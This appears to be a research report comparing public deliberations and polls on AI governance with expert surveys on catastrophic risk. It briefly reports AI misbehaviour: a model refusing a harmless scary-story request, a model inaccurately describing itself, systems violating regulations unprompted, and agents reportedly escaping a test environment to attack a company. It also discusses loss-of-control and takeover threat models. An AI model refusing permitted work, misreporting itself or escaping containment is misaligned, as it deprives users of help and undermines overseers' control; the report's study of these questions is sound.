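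None of the seed statements mentions ruling, controlling or eradicating humans, so participants supplied those ideas. It is less certain that they raised the concern entirely unprompted, because one seed mentioned threats to humanity. The first people to add statements had already voted on all 21 seeds, but later contributors may never have seen that one. This is still better evidence of volunteered concern than the risk ranking's statements about AI takeover, because it is not known who wrote those.

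When the organisers merged similar statements, they removed references to an AI's aims. One participant had written about what an AI might *wish* and another about its *ambition*, but the final principles compare responses only by how likely they are to threaten, eradicate, control, rule or lead people. Experts concerned about loss of control worry about a system's aims as well as its actions, so on this point the participants' wording was closer to the experts' views than the published principles are.

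Anthropic's constitution ends with fifteen principles on topics such as threats to humanity, obedience, and an AI's desire for power. The public constitution has three that come close, numbers 7, 24 and 75. These counts exaggerate the difference, because Anthropic often repeated itself while the organisers merged the public's repetitions. But some of Anthropic's ideas have no counterpart on the public list, including a preference for responses that show less concern with self-preservation and self-replication. Their absence doesn't show that the public was unconcerned, since a lay person could be very frightened of an AI takeover without thinking to propose a rule against self-replication.

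The organisers had tagged obedience to the user as relevant to existential risk, and it presumably missed the threshold, though perhaps not by much. A statement that 84% of each group supported would have failed, and on average only about 140 people voted on each statement, so a few votes could have changed the result. Catastrophic risk also gave voters a good reason to hesitate, because an obedient chatbot will help a user who wants to make a pathogen. The result doesn't suggest that the public wanted AI to escape human control, especially as the same voters agreed that AI should never control humans.

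Weapons do not appear in either constitution, in the seed statements or in the examples of rejected statements that Huang and colleagues give. The nearest rule is principle 66, against encouraging unlawful acts or giving advice on how to carry them out, which would cover biological weapons as well as minor crimes such as shoplifting. Most probably, nobody proposed a statement against helping people build biological weapons, since one would very likely have passed. Participants were thinking about how a chatbot should talk to them, as the instructions had encouraged them to do.

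### What a vote for a rule shows

Suppose one of the rules had been "do not help people make weapons". One voter agrees because she has read about AI and pathogens and is badly frightened. Her neighbour agrees because he thinks no chatbot could do that, so he sees no downside to the rule. Their identical votes show what both want the model to do if somebody asks for help making a weapon, but not how likely they think that is, whether it worries them more than scams, or how much usefulness they would give up to prevent it.

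The same problem arises with "The AI should not wish to eradicate humans". The statement passed, but the typical statement nearly passed too. The median score was 0.70, which corresponds to about 84% agreement in both groups. The public constitution also includes principles calling for responses that are "more convenient" and "least scary". These met the same standard, so meeting it doesn't show how important Americans consider a principle.

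The organisers did not rank the principles afterwards. Huang and colleagues say they gave all statements equal weight, although some principles probably mattered more to people than others.

The vote shows that at least one participant thought eradication warranted a rule. It also shows that few voters found the idea too silly to support, because those who did could have passed, and a pass lowered the score as much as a disagreement. This is modest evidence that ordinary people don't regard the whole subject as science fiction.

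Asking voters about rules that involve a trade-off would show more about their priorities. For example, they could consider whether a chatbot should refuse detailed questions about growing viruses even if biology students lose a useful tutor. The two seed statements closest to such a choice were about political values. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the two groups disagreed about them. The pairwise voting in the risk ranking had faults, but it did make people choose between risks.

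### What changed in the model

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially disability.

Human raters also compared the models' answers, including answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful ones. On harmlessness they preferred Anthropic's version by 22 Elo points, which means that it would win about 53% of direct comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant. (One table in the paper labels this score "harmfulness", but the text treats it as harmlessness.)

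The public's rules had effects that voters may not have expected. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied, "Absolutely!", and said it was designed to learn and improve continuously. The other model correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training. Huang and colleagues connect the public model's answer to a principle favouring responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". This principle appealed to voters, but it seems to have made the model describe itself less accurately.

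None of the tests measured whether the public model was less likely to help with weapons, seek power or resist human control. Huang and colleagues did not directly test whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on choosing and evaluating constitutions, noted that no one had yet investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle. It is therefore unknown whether the rule about threatening humanity had any effect. It may have had little chance to, because Anthropic used the same harmful prompts to train both models and did not tailor them to the public's principles.

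### The Recursive Public

OpenAI's grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, called for experiments in a "democratic process for deciding on rules AI systems should follow", according to Rappler's *Generative AI use enriching democratic consultations*. Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, was one of the ten teams OpenAI picked from hundreds of applicants.

Another team came from the British think tank Chatham House, the research organisation AI Objectives Institute, and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese community that develops digital tools for democracy. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team recruited 528 people internationally, 327 young people through a global network and 212 people in Taiwan. More than 700 took part in the online consultations. The project was called "recursive" because the team planned to feed the results of one deliberation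 into the next.

The international group began with a much more open agenda than Anthropic's. Its members used Polis to state their priorities for AI governance. They voted on 389 statements, 307 of which had at least 70% agreement.

The analysts then grouped statements by meaning and found nine themes. Three were about the environment, including AI's energy use and its value for conservation. The other six were equality, international governance, geopolitics, democracy and security, the power of companies and states, and digital rights such as privacy and transparency.

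No theme was about mass-casualty weapons or loss of control, but some statements addressed related risks. Participants agreed that countries were already in an AI arms race and that somebody should prevent it. They also warned of hacking, manipulation and unintended consequences, and wanted AI companies to report on the safety of their models.

Some participants were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and proposed putting AI development under a single company or state body. A consensus of voters opposed this, and also opposed a global AI agency, but supported a permanent global forum. The People's Panel, by contrast, wanted a global governing body. Voters who rejected these remedies may still fear AGI, since a person can do so and think that giving one organisation control of it would make things worse. Many participants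 were also worried about concentrated power in general.

The participants were an unusual sample of the public. About half worked in or around AI, about half lived in the UK and roughly two-thirds were men. The team advertised in several newsletters, including that of Effective Altruism London, part of a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common. This recruitment should have brought in more people worried about frontier risk than a lottery would have, so it is a little surprising that the subject featured so little in the results.

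The map of themes may have left out part of it, however. The analysts included only statements that received a minimum number of votes and on which at least 75% of voters gave the same answer, which cut the 389 statements to 250. They would have excluded a claim about extinction that split voters 60 to 40. Such a split is plausible because Devine and colleagues found geopolitics, security and international governance more divisive than the other themes. The themes also reflect what people wrote rather than how many people cared, so a few environmentalists who submitted many statements could account for much of the three environmental themes.

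Devine and colleagues suggest that technical experts may prioritize the safety of frontier models while civil society groups want immediate action on something like facial recognition. They could have tested this with their data, because half the international group worked in or near AI, but the report does not compare those participants' votes with the others'.

In a later round, the youth group considered a narrower question, whether AI should adapt its answers on subjects like women's rights to local law and culture. Only 2 of 51 statements reached 70% agreement. The groups and questions differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but they fit the team's conclusion that consensus on broad questions may not extend to specific decisions. The same could easily happen with catastrophic risk, since nearly everyone agrees that AI should not threaten humanity but far fewer would agree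 on which chemistry questions a chatbot must refuse.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies with about 1,000 people that informed some earlier revisions of the Model Spec, the company's guidance for its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a larger effort.

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the rankings. They also scored OpenAI's criteria for a good answer and wrote criteria of their own. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

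They agreed about 80% of the time. If that figure is the share of response pairs they ranked in the same order, chance alone would produce 50%, so the agreement is substantial but not overwhelming. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The changes included new guidance on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an AI news article. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, lists two proposals the company did not adopt, one on tailored political content and one on erotica.

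OpenAI's account of the results does not mention weapons or loss of control, because the company chose prompts for which the ideal behaviour might be subjective. One of them, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was a request for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini. Reasonable people can differ about how a chatbot should respond to that, but hardly anyone would consider it subjective whether a chatbot should explain how to spread a pathogen. Participants could express concerns in their own words, but only while explaining which response to a prompt they preferred. They therefore had little opportunity to raise catastrophic risk, and its absence from the findings is not evidence of what they thought about it.

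Public input also had less influence over the strictest rules. The Model Spec ranks instructions in a hierarchy, and OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes at higher levels, especially the "platform" level, where its own rules override those of developers and users. A ban on helping with biological weapons belongs at that level. OpenAI has a reasonable case for not letting a survey of 1,000 people loosen such a ban, but this approach gave the public the most influence over the rules with the lowest stakes.

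OpenAI's internal review exposed a more general weakness of judging answers one at a time. Staff considered whether a permissive rule could allow mass manipulation, which no participant could see in a single conversation. A helpful answer about persuading voters may be harmless when one student requests it and dangerous when a campaign requests it a million times. The risk of answering questions about pathogens also depends on how many people ask, but one malicious user among millions might be enough to cause serious harm. People reviewing individual prompts would have to consider everyone else who might send them, and nothing in the design encouraged this.

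OpenAI lists several of these limits itself. Participants did not weigh one principle against another, and the company did not take the final proposals back to them for approval. It released the data for other researchers.

OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in mechanisms like collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". To serve that purpose, a future study would have to include prompts about control, such as whether an AI agent should ever continue a task after its user has told it to stop.

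## Citizens' assemblies and polls on AI policy, 2024 to 2026

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, and French-speaking Switzerland held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. No AI company commissioned either one, and the members of each chose which issues to work on. They wrote mostly about work, education, and how to tell human output from AI output. Both groups also wanted people to stay in charge of AI, and the Belgian panel asked for global agreements and for human responsibility in war. Neither group mentioned extinction or biological weapons, or proposed limits on the most powerful models.

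Most other exercises in this period had narrower subjects. Stanford's national deliberation in October 2025, for instance, was about a state law on decision-making algorithms. No mini-public that asked lay people directly about superintelligence, a pause in AI development or catastrophic risk appears to have published results by early October 2026, although a small or local one could easily have gone unnoticed.

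### The survey before the Swiss assembly

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. Forty people met for four full days over two weekends. According to the final report, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office, inviting people to fill in a questionnaire and say whether they could attend. Of the 734 who answered, 177 volunteered, and the organisers drew the 40 from these in a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and political position.

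This method is sounder than that of the People's Panel, which drew from an opt-in list. The weighting also reduced the bias towards people with a university-level education, who made up 49% of volunteers but 38% of the final assembly. But nine in ten recipients did not answer the letter, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some who did not feel familiar with AI.

The questionnaire listed six possible problems and asked how much each one worried people.

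| Problem | Very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|
| Malicious uses such as hacking and cyberattacks | 81% |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% |
| Loss of privacy and misuse of personal data | 65% |
| AI systems becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% |
| Job losses | 59% |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% |

Uncontrollable AI came ahead of jobs and bias, as advanced AI had in the 2023 risk ranking for OpenAI. It led jobs by only four points, which would mean little by itself, but the gap was much wider when respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing "uncontrolled or dangerous AI" received 21.3% of all the answers, compared with 9.1% for preventing unemployment. Data protection received 36.4%, which the report elsewhere gives as 68% of respondents. By the same conversion, about 40% of respondents chose uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and about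 17% chose unemployment.

Respondents chose these concerns from options the organisers wrote, and "dangerous" could cover a faulty medical device as well as a rogue system. Still, the survey weakens the claim that people outside the field worry only about their jobs and their data. All 40 assembly members came from this group of respondents, so one could reasonably have expected them to make a proposal or two about losing control of AI.

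### How the Swiss members chose their issues

On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works and covered its history, its data, computing and energy needs, open models, and Swiss initiatives. Two members of the National Council, Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, then discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. On the second day, the participants heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of CH++, an association that promotes technological expertise in Swiss politics. Participants could question the speakers. The report describes no session on weapons or on systems escaping human control.

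After the talks, the members formulated issues in groups and voted on them in plenary, which left eight clusters. On the third day they reduced these to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. The report names only the final five. One of the others could have been about dangerous AI, so the members may have considered the subject and given it a lower priority rather than overlooked it.

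Five groups, one for each issue, then wrote objectives and proposals. They addressed some proposals to society and some to policymakers, and the whole assembly debated them and voted where necessary. The report's stated total is 20 proposals, but its final list has 19, because the fifth issue has only one for society. The table gives shortened versions.

| Issue | Proposals for society | Proposals for policymakers |
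|---|---|---|
| Role of the state | Politicians, experts and citizens jointly guide and assess the national AI strategy; stronger national and international research | A federal office for AI and new technologies; lasting funds for research and development |
| Access and healthy use | Support for schools, media and associations that explain AI and deal with dependency; local events that put human contact first | Expert groups for training and risk prevention; more money for social, cultural, sporting and artistic activities |
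| Work | Protective measures and updated training; part of the funds of unions and umbrella organisations to go to retraining | A tax or levy on providers that cause lasting job losses; help with career changes, for example through unemployment insurance |
| Origin of content | A label with a tamper-proof signature for human work; a right for authors to refuse AI use of their work | Federal recognition and promotion of the label; stronger copyright in national and international law |
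| Responsible practice | Courses for all ages on data protection, scams and the dangers of AI | Legislation and an independent body that audits ethical compliance; a federal task force against cybercrime that AI makes worse |

The request for research funds lists EPFL as a possible recipient, along with other universities and Apertus, an open Swiss language model. An EPFL professor had given the main talks, so the members, like those of the People's Panel, were agreeing with their hosts, though they may well have been right to. The members rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and 57% of the survey's respondents had already said they trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies.

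### Control without a proposal

None of the proposals is about loss of control or military use. The cybercrime task force comes closest to a frontier concern, because cyberattacks were one of the dangers that governments named at Bletchley. But the same group asked for lessons in spotting scams, so its members were probably thinking more of fraud and hacked accounts than of an attack on a power grid. Only the proposals on research and copyright have an international element. The new federal office is supposed to respect "Swiss values", including peace and neutrality. A government could base a policy on autonomous weapons on those values, but the members did not propose one.

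The members' clearest statement about control is in the preamble, which the organisers compiled from spontaneous remarks at the end of the assembly. Under the heading "AI, good servant, bad master", the members reject "AI making decisions in their place". They call for limits on how much AI systems can decide autonomously and for a relationship of control rather than dependence.

This goes further than the approval step that participants in Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum liked, because it would limit how much a system can decide in the first place. A regulator could use that principle to restrict a frontier agent. However, the rest of the preamble is about keeping human friends, protecting young people from dependency and leaving everyone free not to use AI. The members were probably thinking of people who let a chatbot run their lives, which is close to the slower kind of loss of control,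 and not of a system that resists being switched off.

It is also uncertain how far the members raised the point unprompted, because all of them had filled in a questionnaire that mentioned AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. But no speaker seems to have pressed the idea on them, and they returned to it when they could have talked about anything.

Although 63% of the survey's respondents were worried about uncontrollable AI, the worry led to no proposals, probably partly because the survey named the risk while the facilitators asked an open question. A person can be sincerely worried about uncontrollable AI when a form mentions it, yet think first of her son's apprenticeship when a facilitator asks what matters. The format also favoured problems that Switzerland can solve. The first issue was about the state's role "in Switzerland", and the proposals were addressed to Swiss society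 and Swiss policymakers. A Swiss federal office can fund retraining but has little power over which AI models an American or Chinese company trains. The survey's responses had a similar national focus, with 31% giving the Swiss government the main responsibility for AI governance and only 7% giving it to international organisations.

Four days of learning may also have calmed people down. The 39 members who completed the exit survey reported a more favourable view of AI than before, and the shift was statistically significant. However, there was no control group, and a better opinion of AI in general need not mean less fear of its worst outcomes. The preamble does say that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but the members responded by calling on the authorities to act without delay and did not ask anyone to slow AI down.

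### Belgium's panel of 2024

The Belgian foreign ministry ran its panel while Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council. It sent letters to 16,200 random addresses, 1,170 people accepted, and a balanced lottery selected 60 of them, according to the Belgian presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The organisers sent half the letters to people in less favourable economic circumstances, who volunteer less often. The participants met on three weekends between February and April 2024 and received €320 each. All 60 attended at the start, and only three dropped out.

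The organisers kept the agenda about as open as possible. Members began by trying out 15 applications, saying what they thought and felt, and writing questions, because starting with a lecture on the challenges of AI would have framed everything that followed. Speakers from universities, business and government then responded to the members' points. The organisers set three broad questions: how AI should develop in Europe, what its risks and opportunities are, and what European institutions and companies should focus on over the next five years. The five-year horizon may have discouraged talk of more distant dangers, though many experts in 2026 would say that such dangers could arise within five years.

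The members produced nine messages:

1. AI should help workers without replacing them.
2. Schools and the public need to learn how to deal with it.
3. The economic system may have to change, and monopolies are unsustainable.
4. AI offers unprecedented opportunities for research.
5. Its environmental footprint has to count.
6. Deepfakes and unreliable information are a serious risk to people and democracy.
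7. The EU should invest, and defend its values.
8. The EU should take the lead on global agreements.
9. People must stay involved in decisions that use AI, and human contact must remain.

The members used their strongest language about deepfakes, a harm they could already see. They wrote that the impact of deepfakes on democracy "cannot be overstated", and they were surprised that the EU's AI Act treated them as low risk rather than high risk, as they wanted. According to a notice from Press Club Brussels Europe, the conclusion was that a gap remained between citizens' concerns and the act, above all on deepfakes and the environment.

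### Global agreements, war and the word "control"

The Belgian panel gave more space to international limits than the Swiss assembly did. Its members pointed out that the world has agreements on nuclear weapons, landmines and the climate but none on AI. They wanted agreements on ethics, the climate impact of AI, and social justice. Ethics included using AI without doing harm, controlling flows of information, and setting basic rules for AI in armed conflict. They suggested starting with willing countries, as the landmine treaty did, and letting others join later.

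The comparison with nuclear weapons shows how large a change the members expected, and one of them seems to have had destruction in mind. The panel's introduction opens with a poem in which a member called Jonny starts with TNT and the splitting of the atom and warns that the genie is out of the bottle. But the agreements the members went on to describe would not limit what a frontier model can do. Even an excellent treaty on AI's carbon footprint and the digital divide would not prevent a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

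The members also worried that global agreements might slow AI development in Europe to the advantage of other powers. They wanted to balance promoting European values with keeping up a rapid pace. They asked for more public and private investment, quicker decisions and looser rules on public money for European AI companies. This is the closest either assembly came to the question of a pause, and the Belgians leaned against slowing down. It doesn't show that they would have rejected a pause that bound every country, because nobody asked them about one.

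On defence, the members wrote that ultimate responsibility in war must remain with humans, but they did not rule out machines that decide whom to kill. They could "accept the idea of a decision by a machine" if people were involved at the input stage and controlled the data it used. By that standard, a drone could choose its own target as long as someone had checked what went into it. The members thought AI might hit targets more accurately, with less collateral damage, and that a machine without emotions might sometimes advise staying out of a conflict. The organisers had partly prompted the subject by including defence among the 15 demonstrations on the first weekend, though the members chose to keep it.

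The phrase "losing control" does appear in the panel's text, but anyone searching for it would be misled. The members feared that Europe, dependent on foreign companies, was losing control over which AI products are developed. That is a worry about markets and sovereignty. Three of their other ideas have more to do with frontier risk:

- People in every profession should keep enough basic knowledge to take over when AI systems fail, for example during a cyberattack or a power cut.
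- Free access to AI technology makes abuse by unfriendly countries more likely and calls for protection.
- Europe should be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems from its market after misuse or a breach of its rules.

The first would work against gradual dependence, and the second is a concern about misuse that many security experts share. The power to withdraw a dangerous model might be useful, but it comes after the harm and does nothing about models that run outside Europe or that people have already downloaded. The members did not connect any of these ideas to mass casualties.

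Unlike the People's Panel, the Belgians voted on each message and recorded their disagreements. Nearly everyone approved all nine. The few objections concerned economics, where some members felt they knew too little, and the principle that polluters should pay. One man agreed with the content of the message on human involvement but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to contribute to the debate.

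Members completed a questionnaire before and after the panel. On a scale from 1 to 5, their trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, which is surprising because the group's first message was about protecting workers. Members may have come to see job losses as a problem that governments can manage. With at most 60 people and no control group, these results are rough indications, and the organisers warn against generalising from them. The question about worry did not specify a risk, so the fall does not show that members became less worried about catastrophe.

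### Stanford's deliberation on the Colorado act

Stanford held its national deliberation in October 2025, a few weeks before the Swiss assembly, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups of 273 and 67 people. Participants discussed the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes as covering predictive algorithms that make decisions, not generative AI. Such an algorithm might estimate whether a rental applicant will pay the rent, or which of 300 job candidates deserves an interview. The discussion covered the use of these algorithms in workplaces, healthcare and housing, as well as consumer rights and the legal duties of the companies that develop or use the algorithms.

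A poll on these proposals can show whether informed Americans think a landlord owes a rejected applicant an explanation, or whether the software's developer should share the blame for discrimination. It cannot measure concern about frontier AI systems, because the act does not regulate those systems.

A similar poll on California's act of September 2025 would have to cover biological weapons and loss of control. The Colorado sample was also very small, at 52 people. Even a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly 14 points, compared with about 7 for the national group, so a 60% majority in Colorado could easily be due to chance.

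The law did not last in the form the participants discussed. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) recounts that a federal lawsuit challenged the act on constitutional grounds and that a presidential order of December 2025 criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination. The lawsuit led to a stay of enforcement because a working group's bill was likely to replace the act, and that bill became the basis of a narrower law in 2026. Tying a poll to a real statute gives legislators answers they can use, but these answers were out of date within a year.

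Another American project briefs people within the survey itself. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, wrote a questionnaire on AI policy that begins with "immediate concerns" about programs already in use. Its examples include biased treatment, flawed decisions, and AI programs that "violated regulations, though they were not instructed to do so", which is a small failure of control. Someone who reads this and then supports stricter rules has expressed a prompted concern about systems that depart from their instructions, a concern that the Colorado poll's topics did not invite.

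### Later exercises with narrower subjects

South Korea planned a much larger panel than Belgium's or Switzerland's. Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) describes a panel of 200 people, half of them aged 15 to 34, whom a presidential committee recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. They were to study briefings and online lectures for ten days, question experts, and then meet for two days on 19 and 20 September 2026. The organisers called the process "agenda-forming", meaning that citizens would identify policy issues rather than take sides on a proposal. But the organisers had already limited the subject to income security, basic services, jobs, funding and reinvestment. A group of 20 experts and 20 panel members is due to submit policy proposals in November. The proposals will give some indication of how people want to share the gains from AI, but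 they are unlikely to address catastrophic risk.

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience brought together about 150 people from all 27 EU countries for three sessions. They discussed AI alongside political transparency, social media, inequality and crisis preparedness, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Their 23 recommendations fall under four headings: citizen participation, the gap between citizens and institutions, information and technology, and social cohesion. The information and technology heading covers reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy. Because the panel was about democracy, it was likely to treat AI as a source of false information.

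SUTD's *Citizens ReAssembled* describes a project in Singapore in which citizens with a range of views took part in four workshops on AI and the creative industry. A one-day assembly in Edinburgh had a wider agenda, but its 99 participants came mainly from government, the health service, finance, universities and civil society, with some members of the public. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* gives their recommendations on skills, infrastructure and health data. The participants also asked the UK government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, which could in principle consider any risk its members chose.

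### Proposals for an assembly on catastrophic risk

Lay people also discuss superintelligence outside formal exercises. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* prints a group conversation in which a speaker called Nitin wants preventive measures now, before AI reaches AGI or superintelligence, "because it may not be stopped by us". Another speaker complains that even the most knowledgeable people who want to stop AI cannot suggest a feasible way to do it. People who join a discussion for a peace magazine are probably more worried about global disasters than most, so the conversation can't show how common such views are. It does suggest that lay people can quite quickly reach the difficult question of how to stop AI.

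In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a citizens' assembly on frontier AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. She argues that it could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI, which slogans will not do. Connected by Data's campaign, *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, aims to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. Its September 2026 update covered how to design such assemblies, so this work is still at an early stage.

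Landemore's case depends partly on what an assembly would decide, and the Belgian panel is a reason for caution. After three weekends, its members wanted Europe to go faster. They had not heard a full argument about catastrophic risk, and a world assembly would have less reason to fear that one region would fall behind. Even so, an organiser who expects members to vote for slowing down would need to make sure they also hear from people who think delay would cause deaths, for example by making new medicines arrive later.

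The wording of the question would matter just as much. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values, which does not usually require members to diagnose a technical incident. On that view, forty lay people should not have to estimate the chance that a new model helps a novice build a biological weapon. Organizers could tell them that experts put the chance between negligible and one in a hundred, and ask whether a company should be allowed to release the model anyway.

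## How lay priorities compare with experts' priorities

Experts have no single list of priorities, and their survey answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a December 2024 survey, 43% of AI researchers said they were substantially or extremely concerned about AI causing a catastrophe. In another survey, from summer 2024, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry.

Lay people seem at least as worried about catastrophe as researchers when both rate lists of dangers, but both groups mostly name something else when asked what matters most. For example, 63% of those who answered the questionnaire before the Swiss assembly were worried about uncontrollable AI, yet the assembly made no proposal about it. Lay people and researchers differ more clearly on how much good AI will do and whether the public should have a say in it.

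### Eight risks in the international report

The nearest thing to an agreed expert list is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio and colleagues assess eight risks there without ranking them:

- **Malicious use:** scams and other criminal content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own choices and act on them.

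Weapons and loss of control are the clearest routes to catastrophe, and a large enough cyberattack could be another. The other risks are closer to what the panels discussed. For example, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. On autonomy, they cite a study in which clinicians who had used AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

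Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025 and judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, which they define as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article. That incident was much less serious than the loss of control Bengio and colleagues describe, but experts might answer questions about control differently now.

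The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier, and left broader concerns to others, including a United Nations scientific panel. The Belgian panel put the environment among its nine messages, the Swiss assembly asked for stronger copyright, and the People's Panel had a red line on personal data. Comparing the panels only with the 2026 edition would therefore exaggerate the difference between lay and expert priorities, because part of that difference comes from how the experts divided up the work.

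### What AI researchers say

Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The organisers collected answers to the latest one in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. They emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

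In the best-known question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and some very high estimates raised the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

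Researchers also rated how concerned they were about various scenarios over the next thirty years.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian regimes use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
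| Inequality grows | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Portfolio gives one range for the three middle scenarios. Many more researchers were seriously worried about engineered viruses than about an AI with the wrong goals. These are the two main catastrophic risks, so a single average for "catastrophic risk" would hide the difference in expert concern.

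Researchers also disagreed about what to do. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. However, 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

The probabilities should be treated with some caution. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be fairly close, and it is unclear why they are 56 years apart. If a change of wording can move a forecast that far, the median of 10% is best read as a sign that many researchers take the danger seriously rather than as a measurement of the danger.

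*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is based on 4,260 responses to a survey sent in June and July 2024 to 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Among the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, the most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

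That figure slightly understates concern about control, because O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%) and for people losing their agency to automation (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, since one answer could count in several categories. That upper limit is still a small minority, but it is more than twice the share for existential risk alone and not far below the share for malicious use.

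The two surveys can both be right. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name scams when allowed only one worry, because scams are already happening. Each question also favours certain answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in an earlier AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar criticism. But a question that allows only one worry leaves out any others, including severe dangers that the respondent considers unlikely.

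Familiarity with the arguments may explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the same uncertainty applies to lay people, who have usually heard even less about the arguments.

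Some current and former researchers at leading AI companies have publicly given very high estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about a half in interviews published in 2026 by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Palisade says its interviewees are not representative and include a disproportionate number of safety staff. The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents frontier company staff, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample.

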